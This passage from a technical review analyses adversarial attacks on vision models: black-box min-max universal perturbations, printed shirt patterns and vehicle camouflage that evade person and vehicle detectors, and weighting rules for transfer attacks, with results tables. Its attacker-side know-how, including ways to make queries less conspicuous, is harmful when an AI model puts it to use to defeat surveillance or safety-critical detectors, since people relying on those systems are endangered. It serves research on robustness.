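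The clipped margin loss isn't smooth, as the section on the algorithm explained, so it doesn't meet the assumptions of the ZO-Min-Max theorem. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) gives a gradient-free method for non-smooth objectives, but it uses a weaker kind of stationarity, which depends on the gradients in a small neighbourhood instead of at one point. These results all concern stationarity, and none guarantees a successful attack. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that known black-box attacks generally lack such a guarantee.

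### Two networks and forty images

Liu and colleagues tested ZO-Min-Max on Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, using 20 random images from each of two ImageNet classes. The attack searched for a universal perturbation, a single change added to all 40 images. It used four weights, one for each combination of network and class. The loss for each combination was the average margin over its 20 images, with each image's margin clipped at zero.

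Computing all four losses once takes 80 predictions, since each of the 40 images goes through both networks. Each iteration does this 11 times, so it takes 880 predictions. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* gives the number of queries as ten times the number of iterations, but it counts one evaluation of the whole objective as a single query. A service that charges by the image would charge for 880,000 predictions over 1,000 iterations.

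The version with exact gradients reached a slightly lower loss than ZO-Min-Max on all four combinations. Its distance from stationarity also became smaller, while that of ZO-Min-Max levelled off, as the theory predicts. The difference in loss is small given that an attacker using ZO-Min-Max can't see inside the networks.

A second comparison replaced the single weight step with exact maximisation, which computes the best weights every time it evaluates the objective, using the projection formula from the section on the algorithm. Exact maximisation made faster progress at first, but later the two methods reached almost the same losses. The single-step method started more slowly because its weights lag behind the exact weights by roughly ten iterations. Liu and colleagues use $\beta=0.01$ and a penalty coefficient of 5, which corresponds to $\gamma=10$, so each step moves the weights a tenth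 of the way to their exact values, before projection.

Exact maximisation needs no more queries than a single step, and the extra computation is trivial for four weights, so an attacker who pays for every query has little reason to prefer the single step in this problem. The comparison slightly favours exact maximisation, because Liu and colleagues tried five step sizes for it and reported the best.

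Only the comparison with averaging tests the learned weights. ZO-Min-Max achieved a much lower loss than averaging on the hardest combination, which is probably Inception-V3 with the first class, judging by the order in which the paper lists the networks. ZO-Min-Max gave that combination the largest weight and ResNet-50 with the second class the smallest.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments didn't establish how much of the advantage of learned weights came from the low clipping level. The ImageNet result is relevant because learned weights still helped the hardest combination, even though each loss stops at zero. When no perturbation fools every image, averaging can still favour the combinations that are easiest to fool. But the comparison covers only losses, so it doesn't show how many more images the learned weights fooled.

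ZO-Min-Max succeeded on about 16 out of 20 images (80%) in each combination. The share of images that fooled both networks is probably not much lower, because the same images tended to be difficult to attack on both. PGD also needed many iterations to find separate perturbations for the images on which the shared perturbation failed.

The experiment shows that the method can work on full-size ImageNet networks with very noisy gradient estimates, but it doesn't establish a reliable success rate. The attack built the perturbation on the same images used to measure success, so the rate on new images from the two classes would probably be lower. Even with an independent test sample, 16 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The paper's list of settings also gives no value for the size limit $\epsilon$, which makes the success rate hard to interpret.

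We can also learn little about difficulty from four weights. A large weight on one network with one class may reflect a resistant network, a resistant class, or a few hard-to-attack images among the 20. With only two networks, the experiment doesn't show how the advantage over averaging changes as the number of target models grows.

*Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) studies how much the output of gradient-free descent-ascent depends on individual training examples. The bound is of the same order as with exact gradients, which suggests that estimating gradients need not make the output generalise worse to new images. But the permitted step size shrinks as the number of variables grows, so the bound is hard to apply to large images.

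### Later query-based attacks

No later query-only attack seems to learn weights over several target models, but a short search could easily have missed one. Several newer attacks solve related problems with a single target or a plain average over several.

*You Only Query Once* (2021) also builds universal perturbations, but it spreads its queries over many images instead of returning to the same 40. Its targeted attack on a single ResNet-50 succeeded more than 20% of the time with one query per image and more than 66% with two. The attack uses extra unlabelled images, so the total number of queries can still be large. This might make a min-max attack on several models much less conspicuous, since no image would appear in thousands of nearly identical queries.

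*VisualJevBench* (2026) describes a search for universal attacks on models that answer several types of question about images. The search tests each candidate on all the training images and keeps the one with the highest average success rate, weighting each question type equally. A candidate that works very well on easy types can beat one that works moderately well on all of them. Choosing the candidate with the highest worst-case success rate would avoid this without further queries, because the search already measures the rate for each type.

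*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) covers networks with different architectures but reports results for each target separately. For example, its targeted attack on the image model DeiT-Base succeeded 64.05% of the time with an average of 60 queries. Separate rates don't show how often one perturbation would fool all the targets.

Some attacks adjust weights in response to queries, including the one in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). That attack weights surrogate models, which the attacker can run directly, and queries a single target.

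## Printed patterns against several object detectors

The attacks so far change the pixels of an image file. A physical attack changes an object in front of the camera, such as a printed shirt, and the attacker can't control the lighting, the distance or the camera. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues explain in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) that imperceptible changes rarely survive these conditions, and that printing also loses fine detail. Physical attacks therefore use large, visible patterns, limited mainly by the area they cover instead of by the small $\epsilon$ of the earlier sections.

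The target is usually an object detector, which locates and names objects. It produces many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and reports those whose score exceeds a threshold. YOLO detectors do this in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. A pattern built for one design often fails on the other, so an attacker who doesn't know which detector a camera uses has a reason to attack both.

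### Averaging over conditions, weighting over detectors

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, designed shirt patterns that make a detector miss the wearer. For detector $i$ and one video frame, their attack loss is

$$f_i=\max_{j\in B}\;\max(p_j,\,c)$$

where $B$ is the set of boxes that overlap the wearer enough and $p_j$ is the confidence that box $j$ contains a person. The loss takes the largest score because one confident box is enough for a detection. The floor $c$ works like the clipping level $\kappa$ in the margin loss.

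The pattern must keep working as the cloth folds and the view changes, so Xu and colleagues average the loss over $M$ frames and over random transformations $t$:

$$\phi_i(\delta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[f_i(x_m(\delta,t))\bigr]$$

Here $x_m(\delta,t)$ is frame $m$ with the transformed pattern on the shirt. The transformations simulate changes in size, brightness, contrast and blur, and the colour shift caused by printing. They also simulate folds using thin plate splines, which are smooth warps fitted to how points on a real shirt move as the wearer walks.

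The attack on $K$ detectors then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\phi_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Bigl\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{K}\Bigr\|_2^2+\lambda g(\delta)$$

The last term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It doesn't depend on the weights, so the weight problem is the same as in APGDA, with $\phi_i$ in place of $F_i$.

The attack averages each detector's loss over the views, then weights the detectors based on those averages. Suppose one detector has a loss of 0.2 from the front and 0.9 from the side, while another has 0.6 from both. The averages are 0.55 and 0.6, so the second detector gets more weight, although the first detector's side view has the highest loss. This order makes sense if one unknown detector will capture the wearer from many views. An attacker who needed the pattern to work from every view could weight each detector-view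 pair separately, but would then have many more losses to balance.

Equal average losses don't guarantee equal attack success either. For example, two detectors may both give the wearer an average score of 0.5 when the detection threshold is 0.7. If one scores 0.5 in every frame, it always misses the wearer, but if the other alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, it misses in only half the frames.

Each loss is a confidence between 0 and 1, so the two detectors' losses are at least nominally on the same scale. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma=1$, so by the formula for the exact weights, a gap of 0.2 between the average losses gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and one detector would get all the weight only if the gap reached 1. The learned weights can therefore be only moderately unequal unless the attack fools one detector almost completely and the other hardly at all.

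### When the T-shirt trade is worth making

Xu and colleagues compared learned and equal weights digitally, by inserting the patterns into 534 frames from 10 recorded videos filmed in the same places as the training videos. They counted a frame as a success if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes.

| Pattern optimised for | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on YOLOv2 |
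|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN only | 61% | 13% |
| YOLOv2 only | 10% | 74% |
| Both, equal weights | 32% | 60% |
| Both, min-max | 47% | 53% |

The paper reports that min-max improves success by 15% on Faster R-CNN and reduces it by 7% on YOLOv2. The table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, success rises by 47% on Faster R-CNN and falls by 12% on YOLOv2.

For an attacker who wants the best guarantee against either detector, min-max is better than equal weights, since its lower success rate is 47% instead of 32%. An attacker who can estimate the chance $p$ of meeting Faster R-CNN should compare expected success, which is $(53-6p)\%$ for min-max and $(60-28p)\%$ for equal weights. On these figures, min-max is the best choice when $p$ is between about 0.36 and 0.74. Below that range the pattern for YOLOv2 alone is best, and above it the pattern for Faster R-CNN alone is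 best. The equal-weight pattern is never the best choice, because it does better than min-max only when $p$ is below about 0.32, where the YOLOv2 pattern does better still.

If the attacker picks one of the single-detector patterns at random, using the best possible probabilities, the guaranteed success rate is about 39%. This is higher than the equal-weight pattern's rate but lower than the min-max pattern's.

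These calculations treat the detectors separately, but some places may run both on the same video. An attacker would then have to fool both at once. The paper doesn't report this all-model success rate. Based on the separate rates, it could be anywhere from 0 to 32% with equal weights and from 0 to 47% with min-max.

Frames from the same video are also very similar, so 534 frames carry much less information than 534 independent tests, and a difference of 7 points could partly be chance. A second comparison, without the model of cloth folds, supports the direction of the result. Min-max raised success on Faster R-CNN from 16% to 32% and lowered it on YOLOv2 from 31% to 27%. Modelling the cloth helped at least as much as learning the weights, since adding the folds to the min-max attack raised success by 15 points on Faster R-CNN and 26 on YOLOv2.

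Xu and colleagues did not report a physical test of the min-max pattern. The shirts they printed came from single-detector attacks, which succeeded in 57% of frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN in 24 new videos, down from 74% and 61% digitally. Printing can also reverse which pattern works better. A less smooth pattern for YOLOv2 succeeded in more digital frames than the chosen one (82% to 74%) but in fewer physical frames (51% to 57%). The 15-point gain from learned weights might survive printing, but the digital test is not enough to show that.

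### DOEPatch and the failure of hand-set weights

*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same simplex and penalty to attack combinations of YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. After each pattern update, it takes a projected ascent step on the weights, as APGDA does. The paper describes the loss as an energy, but in practice computes it from the confidence scores of the boxes.

The main difference from the T-shirt attack is that Tan and colleagues add up the scores of all person boxes above a threshold of 0.4 instead of taking the largest score. (As written, their formula replaces lower scores with 0.4 instead of dropping them, so a detector with 1,000 weak boxes would have a loss of 400 that no pattern could reduce.) A sum gives the attack a gradient from every confident box, but it also makes the loss depend on how many boxes a detector produces.

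Summing the box scores matters because the penalty is weak, with $\gamma=0.1$, and the weight step is large, with $\beta=0.78$. Suppose one detector has ten boxes with a score of 0.8 each and another has two with a score of 0.9 each. Their losses are 8 and 1.8, so a single step from equal weights puts all the weight on the first detector, although the second has the more confident boxes. Unless the implementation rescales the sums, any gap between the losses above about 1.3 has this effect. Tan and colleagues warn that large changes in the weights can make training oscillate. Because the weights were learned, they didn't have to set one for each detector, but they still had to tune $\beta$, which they did by comparing the patterns that different values produced.

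The digital tests used 288 photographs of people and measured average precision (AP), which combines how many people a detector finds with how many false detections it makes. A lower AP means a more successful attack. On unaltered images, AP was 87.00% for YOLOv3 and 91.04% for Faster R-CNN. The paper's descriptions of the patterns imply that the fixed weights below are in the order Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3.

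| Pattern | AP on YOLOv3 | AP on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN only | 80.28% | 50.97% |
| YOLOv3 only | 32.89% | 85.70% |
| Fixed weights 0.5, 0.5 | 82.66% | 50.29% |
| Fixed weights 0.2, 0.8 | 82.71% | 47.83% |
| Fixed weights 0.15, 0.85 | 82.06% | 54.83% |
| Fixed weights 0.1, 0.9 | 66.08% | 68.85% |
| Fixed weights 0.05, 0.95 | 40.25% | 76.45% |
| Learned weights | 45.09% | 47.10% |

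With equal weights, the attack behaved almost as if it had trained on Faster R-CNN alone. Raising YOLOv3's weight to 0.85 changed little, but at 0.95 the pattern worked mainly on YOLOv3. The worked example with two straight-line losses behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues tested no weights between 0.9 and 0.95, so a better fixed weight may exist, but an attacker would have to search a narrow range to find it.

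Compared with equal weights, the learned weights lowered AP by 37.6 points on YOLOv3 and by 3.2 points on Faster R-CNN. The joint pattern even lowered AP on Faster R-CNN more than the pattern trained on Faster R-CNN alone, which shouldn't happen if the single-detector attack had found its best solution and that solution carried over to the test images. Differences of three or four points may therefore reflect how well each training run went, but the gain on YOLOv3 is far too large to explain this way.

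Learned weights helped much less when the detectors were YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which have similar designs. AP fell from 15.62% to 13.19% on YOLOv2 and from 36.27% to 29.20% on YOLOv3.

With equal weights, the T-shirt attack was weaker against Faster R-CNN, while this one was weaker against YOLOv3. The choice of loss may explain the reversal. *DePatch* (2024) suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to evade because they produce many more candidate boxes than YOLO detectors, and each box is another chance to detect the person. The extra boxes make Faster R-CNN harder to fool if the loss takes only the highest score, but if the loss adds the scores, they may also give Faster R-CNN a larger share of the gradient. The two studies used different versions of YOLO, though, so this remains a guess.

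The physical results are much weaker. Tan and colleagues printed three of the learned-weight patterns on shirts and tested each on 160 images taken at 2 to 4 metres. The table gives the share of images in which the attack succeeded, so here a higher number is better for the attacker.

| Detectors in training | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 | 56.87% | 33.75% | 21.25% |
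| YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | 35.00% | 28.12% | 13.75% |
| All three | 43.75% | 20.62% | 16.87% |

In the physical test, the shirt whose pattern was trained without Faster R-CNN was the most successful against that detector. Digitally, the same pattern was the weakest of the three against it, with an AP of 60.91%, compared with 47.10% and 46.23% for the others. The physical difference is only about a dozen images out of 160, so the new order may be due to chance, but the digital advantage of including Faster R-CNN in training had disappeared. None of the printed shirts used equal weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether learning the weights helped in the physical world.

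### Other ways to balance detectors

Weights that change during training can shift away from the detector that is hardest to fool. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) update their weights by gradient descent on the total loss, whereas a min-max attack uses gradient ascent. With losses of 3 and 1, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.4, or one third and two thirds after rescaling, so the detector with the larger loss gets less weight. Zhu and colleagues use this rule to keep large losses from dominating, but it can neglect a resistant detector. In their digital test, removing the rule raised mean AP by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on three detectors.

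*RPATTACK* (2021), an earlier joint attack on YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, uses the sign of each detector's gradient so that larger gradients don't give one detector more influence. It then sets the weights from the number of objects each detector finds. As printed, the formula gives a detector a weight above 1 only if it finds more objects after the attack than before, so an attack that hides objects would mostly leave the weights equal. *UV-Attack* (2025) instead trains in two stages, because joint training on an R-CNN detector and YOLOv3 converged slowly. It trains on the R-CNN detector for 300 epochs, then on both for another 20.

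The most elaborate scheme, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization Framework*, designs camouflage for vehicles. They choose four detectors whose gradients on the same images are as dissimilar as possible. The attack lowers each detector's confidence scores and flattens its internal response to the vehicle, which is why they call it multi-objective.

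Gradients from dissimilar detectors often point in opposing directions, so the framework adjusts them before combining them. For example, the gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) average to only (0, 0.1). The adjustment makes them perpendicular and equally long, giving about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which average to (0, 0.71), and so strengthens the direction that lowers both losses. The framework applies this separately to small regions of the camouflage, then gives more weight to the adjusted gradients of detectors that are difficult to fool and have a larger share of the detection loss.

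This procedure has a similar effect to a min-max attack, but it isn't one, because it sets the weights by a rule instead of maximising over the simplex. Its adjusted gradients are also generally no longer the gradients of the original losses. A saddle point of the min-max problem is therefore not necessarily a fixed point of the procedure.

The closest comparison with equal weights is a digital test that combined a detector with a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Compared with equal-weight summation, the full scheme lowered the detector's AP from 57.12% to 46.59% and the segmentation model's overlap with the true vehicle area from 59.35% to 37.91%. The attack improved against both models, without the trade-off seen on the T-shirt, but the test changed the gradients and the weights together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

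In the simulator, the camouflage succeeded on 76.81% of images against the four training detectors. In the physical test, on a 1:18 scale model car, it succeeded on 65.71%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

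## Unseen models and other rules for setting weights

In the attacks so far, the attacker had a list of target models, and min-max weights strengthened the attack on the one that was hardest to fool. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a perturbation on surrogate models and then uses it against a model that isn't on the list, without querying that model. The objective doesn't include the unseen model's loss, so no weighting rule can respond to it directly.

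### What the worst-case bound covers

One guarantee does carry over. Let $F_1,\dots,F_K$ be the surrogates' attack losses and $F_u$ the loss of the unseen model. Suppose that $F_u$ never exceeds some weighted average of the surrogate losses, with weights $v$ from the probability simplex. Then

$$F_u(\delta)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}v_iF_i(\delta)\;\le\;\max_i F_i(\delta)$$

The second inequality holds for any weights, as before. If the perturbation makes every surrogate loss negative, $F_u$ is negative too, and the unseen model errs. The attacker doesn't need to know $v$. The min-max attack minimizes the right-hand side, so it gives the best guarantee against all unseen models that meet the condition.

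The condition is strict enough that even a model that averages the surrogates' logits can violate it. Such a model meets the condition in a targeted attack with the margin loss, because the highest score of an average is never more than the average of the highest scores, but it may not in an untargeted attack. Suppose two surrogates give the true class and two wrong classes the scores (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). Both surrogates are wrong, each with a margin of −1. Their average is (2, 1.5, 1.5), which is correct with a margin of 0.5, because the surrogates favor different wrong classes.

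Real unseen models often break the condition. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked four convolutional surrogates jointly, with equal weights. The attack fooled each surrogate on at least 99.4% of 1,000 images, but fooled an unseen vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on only 32.2%. So on at least 65% of the images, the perturbation fooled all four surrogates but not the transformer. On those images, every weighted average of the surrogates' margin losses was negative, while the transformer's margin loss was positive.

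Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove that the expected loss on unseen models is at most the loss on the surrogates plus two penalties. One penalty grows with how sharply the loss changes around the adversarial image, and the other with how much the unseen models differ from the surrogates. An attacker can measure the first penalty but can only guess at the second.

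When the condition does not hold, min-max can transfer worse than equal weights. In the earlier two-model example, with losses $1-4a$ and $0.5-b$ and a budget of $a+b\le1$, min-max gave $(a,b)=(0.3, 0.7)$ and equal weights gave $(1, 0)$. An unseen model with the loss $0.8-2a$ still answers correctly at the min-max point, where its loss is 0.2, but errs at $(1, 0)$. Only $a$ lowers this model's loss, as with model 1, and min-max put most of the budget into $b$, which affects only model 2.

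### Rewarding gradients that transfer

Several newer rules give weight to surrogates whose gradients seem likely to work elsewhere. AdaEA, from Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, tests this on the other surrogates. At each iteration, it takes a trial step along each model's gradient separately. Let $s_{k,i}$ be the cross-entropy error of model $k$ after the trial step for model $i$. The weights are

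$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, not the step size of APGDA, and Chen and colleagues set it to 10. Each ratio compares model $k$'s error after a step along model $i$'s gradient with model $k$'s error after a step along its own gradient.

This rule can favour the easier model. Suppose a resistant model's error is 0.12 after its own trial step and 0.11 after the other model's, while an easy model's error is 3 after its own step and 1.5 after the resistant model's. The easy model's gradient has a ratio of 0.92 and the resistant model's only 0.5, so the easy model gets a weight of 0.985 and the resistant model 0.015. This happens because the resistant model's error barely changes with any step, so the easy model's gradient works almost as well on it as its own. A min-max attack would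 shift weight towards the resistant model.

AdaEA also drops the gradient at pixels where the average cosine similarity of the surrogates' gradients is −0.3 or lower.

*Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents HEAT. To find directions that the surrogates' gradients share, HEAT stacks the gradients in a matrix, applies a singular value decomposition, and adds up the leading directions in proportion to their singular values. The decomposition does not determine the sign of each direction, so an implementation must choose signs that raise the errors. HEAT then takes a first step along this sum, computes each surrogate's gradient at the new point, and weights that gradient by the product of two numbers.

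The first number resembles AdaEA's ratio. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\log s_{j,i}}{s_{j,j}}$$

rescaled so that the numbers sum to one. The logarithm is negative when an error is below 1, which can upset the rescaling. With the two models above, the resistant model gets a weight of about −0.007, so the attack would move very slightly against its gradient.

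The second number is proportional to $1/H_i$, where

$$H_i=-\bigl(S_i\log S_i+A_i\log A_i\bigr)$$

$S_i$ is model $i$'s share of the total error after the first step, and $A_i$ is a share based on how well model $i$'s gradient aligns with the other models' gradients. A temperature setting, taken as 1 here, can sharpen or flatten both shares. Ma and colleagues write that better-aligned models get a larger $A_i$, but their formula uses the reciprocal of the average cosine similarity, which gives those models a smaller one.

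The rule also doesn't consistently give more weight to hard or easy models, because $-S\log S$ is small for shares near 0 and near 1 and largest at about 0.37. If four equally aligned models have 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% of the error, their weights are 0.30, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.23. The most resistant model gets the most weight, as in a min-max attack, but the most thoroughly fooled model doesn't get the least.

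*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SMER, which perturbs the image with one surrogate at a time and sets the ensemble weights by reinforcement learning. The weights have no closed formula like those above because they depend on the learner's reward. For example, if the reward were the weighted sum of the models' errors, the learner would give the most weight to the surrogates that are easiest to fool, unlike a min-max attack.

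### Lowering every loss at once

Multi-objective attacks choose weights that give a direction in which every loss falls. In multiple-gradient descent, the weights minimise the length of the combined gradient:

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\nabla F_i(\delta)\Bigr\|_2^2$$

If the resulting vector $g$ isn't zero, a small enough step along $-g$ lowers all the losses, and those with positive weight fall at the same rate. If $g$ is zero, no direction lowers them all to first order. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, and the attack stops there.

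A min-max solution inside the allowed set is Pareto-stationary too, but it must also put all its weight on the models with the largest loss. Multiple-gradient descent instead sets its weights from the gradients alone, so it tends to favour models with small gradients, whether or not the attack already fools them. With clipped losses, the attack stops once one loss reaches its floor, even if the other models still answer correctly, because that loss has zero gradient and putting all the weight on it gives $g=0$.

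In the earlier two-model example, the gradients are (−4, 0) and (0, −1), so multiple-gradient descent sets the weights to 1/17 and 16/17. Both losses fall equally fast along the direction (1, 4). The attack reaches its budget limit at (0.2, 0.8), where model 2 errs but model 1 still has a loss of 0.2. If the attack continues, projecting each step back into the budget, it drifts to (0, 1), and model 1's loss returns to 1. Unlike equal weights, multiple-gradient descent fails here by favouring model 2.

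Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, found that the plain method can get trapped by a single dominating objective. They add a penalty on the weight that goes to models the attack has already fooled. Their rule minimises the squared length above plus $\lambda\Omega(w)$, where

$$\Omega(w)=\sum_{i\,\text{fooled}}w_i^2+\frac{W^2}{m}$$

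$W$ is the total weight on fooled models, $m$ is the number of models not yet fooled, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty solves the two-model example. The attack moves along (1, 4) as before until it fools model 2 at (0.125, 0.5). From then on, the penalty shifts weight to model 1. With small steps, any $\lambda$ above 0.5 lets the attack fool both models within the budget. The effect is similar to clipping the losses at zero.

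This rule is closer to min-max than AdaEA or HEAT is. It also serves the same purpose, since Bui and colleagues' main measure is the share of inputs that fool every listed model. But the rule's penalty treats all unfooled models alike, whereas a min-max attack gives more weight to those furthest from being fooled. Bui and colleagues argue that concentrating on the worst case generalises less well to other objectives, which is why the min-max attack needs its own penalty to balance the weights.

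### Changing the steps instead of the weights

Some well-known ensemble attacks leave the weights equal and change how the attack uses the gradients. SVRE, from Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, starts from the observation that large differences between the models' gradients can lead the attack to a poor local optimum. It adapts a technique from model training. From a reference perturbation $\delta$, the attack takes several inner steps, each with one randomly chosen surrogate $k$, and corrects that surrogate's gradient:

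$$\nabla F_k(\tilde\delta)-\nabla F_k(\delta)+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\nabla F_i(\delta)$$

Here $\tilde\delta$ is the current inner perturbation. At $\tilde\delta=\delta$, the first two terms cancel and the step follows the average gradient exactly. Elsewhere, the formula's expected value over the random choice of $k$ is still the average gradient. SVRE therefore optimises the equal-weight objective with less noisy steps and does not give extra weight to a resistant surrogate.

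*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the common-weakness attack (CWA), which has two parts. One looks for perturbations where the loss is flat, so that small changes to the image don't undo the attack. The other encourages the surrogates' gradients to point in similar directions, which is meant to bring the best perturbations for each model closer together. Unlike a min-max attack, CWA doesn't solve for worst-case weights over the surrogates.

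### Other attacks called min-max

Several transfer attacks have a min-max objective in which the second player doesn't control model weights. One early example is the reverse adversarial perturbation attack, RAP. It adds a second small perturbation $n$, chosen to undo the attack:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\max_{\|n\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\;F(\delta+n)$$

Suppose the loss is −1 at one perturbation but 0.5 a tiny distance away, and −0.3 throughout a wide region elsewhere. An ordinary attack would choose the first point, while RAP would choose a point in the wide region. A slightly different model is more likely to err at RAP's point too, since a small shift in its loss wouldn't matter there.

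In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, RAP with a single ResNet-50 surrogate fooled the 12 other models and defences on 49.8% of images on average, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary attack with momentum. So a min-max attack can improve transfer without learning weights over models, although RAP needs extra gradient computations for its second player.

The attack by Zheng and colleagues extends RAP to several surrogates. Each surrogate has its own reverse perturbation, and the attack averages the surrogates equally, which amounts to

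$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{X}}\;\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\max_{\|n_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_n}\;F_i(\delta+n_i)$$

This protects the attack against small changes to the image, but an easily fooled surrogate can still outweigh a resistant one in the average. Zheng and colleagues deal with differences between models by choosing surrogates with diverse weaknesses.

In BMAT, from Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, the second player changes the parameters of a single surrogate. Let $J_\theta$ be the error of a network with parameters $\theta$. The inner problem is

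$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\theta}\;\bigl[-J_\theta(x+\delta)-\tau J_\theta(x)\bigr]$$

The second player adapts the surrogate to resist the current perturbation, and the term with $\tau$ keeps the surrogate accurate on the original image. The paper calls the adapted parameters "soft weights", but they are the network's own parameters, not weights over models. BMAT restores the original parameters for each new batch of images. An outer optimisation uses the result to learn a good starting perturbation for an ordinary attack. Liu and colleagues report a 26.2% gain in attack success on ImageNet across ten unseen models.

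M3D (minimizing maximum model discrepancy) is a targeted attack that trains a network to generate adversarial images while reducing the disagreement between two surrogate classifiers.

### Comparisons on unseen models

The transfer comparisons below show how much weighting rules other than min-max gain over equal weights. None of them includes an attack that learns min-max weights, so they can't show whether such weights help against unseen models.

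In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues built untargeted perturbations on four surrogate models (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), with an L∞ limit of 16 on the 255-point scale and 10 iterations. They tested the perturbed images on four unseen transformers and five defences. Their published averages also include the surrogates, but the table leaves them out because nearly every method fools them almost every time. MBA, in the last row, attacks many versions of a surrogate, drawn from a probability distribution over its parameters.

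| Attack | Four transformers | Five defences | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 48.7% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| MBA | 71.0% | 56.6% | 63.0% |

Of the four methods with adaptive weights or regularised gradients that Wang and colleagues cite, only AdaEA beats equal weights overall in their results, by 0.4 points. SVRE, CWA and SMER do worse. These results don't support their conclusion that such methods outperform equal weights. The clear improvement comes from MBA, which adds variety to the surrogates.

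Their targeted test was much harder. With equal weights, the attack produced the chosen label on at least 98.9% of images for ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but on only 40.4% for VGG-16. Min-max weights are designed to correct this kind of imbalance. AdaEA made the imbalance worse, with success rates of 78.2% on Inception-v3, 19.9% on ResNet-50, 5.1% on MobileNet-v2 and 0.5% on VGG-16. One would expect this pattern if a single surrogate took most of the weight. Better balance might not have been enough to make the attack transfer, since the equal-weight attack succeeded on less than 1% of images for each unseen transformer.

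Ma and colleagues found much larger gains for adaptive weights. They used two small convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, with an L∞ limit of 8, and tested eight unseen models.

| Average success on unseen models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 13.0% | 53.3% | 18.4% |
| SVRE | 23.8% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| AdaEA | 32.3% | 60.7% | 38.3% |
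| HEAT | 40.3% | 61.6% | 44.1% |

Much of HEAT's advantage comes from the first step along the shared direction and from momentum, rather than from its weights. On CIFAR-10, adding only that first step raised the success rate from 13.0% to 31.7%, about two thirds of the total gain. In a second CIFAR-10 test, equal weights with momentum reached 44.6%, almost as much as HEAT without momentum (45.4%). HEAT with momentum reached 63.1%.

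The choice of surrogates may explain why the two studies disagree. When Ma and colleagues used only two convolutional surrogates, HEAT raised success on unseen transformers from 3.3% to 5.4%. With the mixed set of four, it raised success from 10.0% to 47.0%. Wang and colleagues used only convolutional surrogates in their benchmark, so there was probably less gradient conflict for an adaptive rule to correct.

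But the equal-weight baseline with mixed surrogates is surprisingly weak. When Ma and colleagues attacked only the two small transformers with equal weights, 43.7% of the images fooled unseen transformers and 32.8% fooled unseen convolutional networks. Adding the two convolutional surrogates lowered these rates to 10.0% and 17.4%, so the attack weakened even against convolutional networks. The added surrogates may have had much larger gradients and dominated the average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report no such harm from mixing the two kinds of network in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025). They average logits, while Ma and colleagues average gradients, so the drop may depend on how the attack combines its surrogates.

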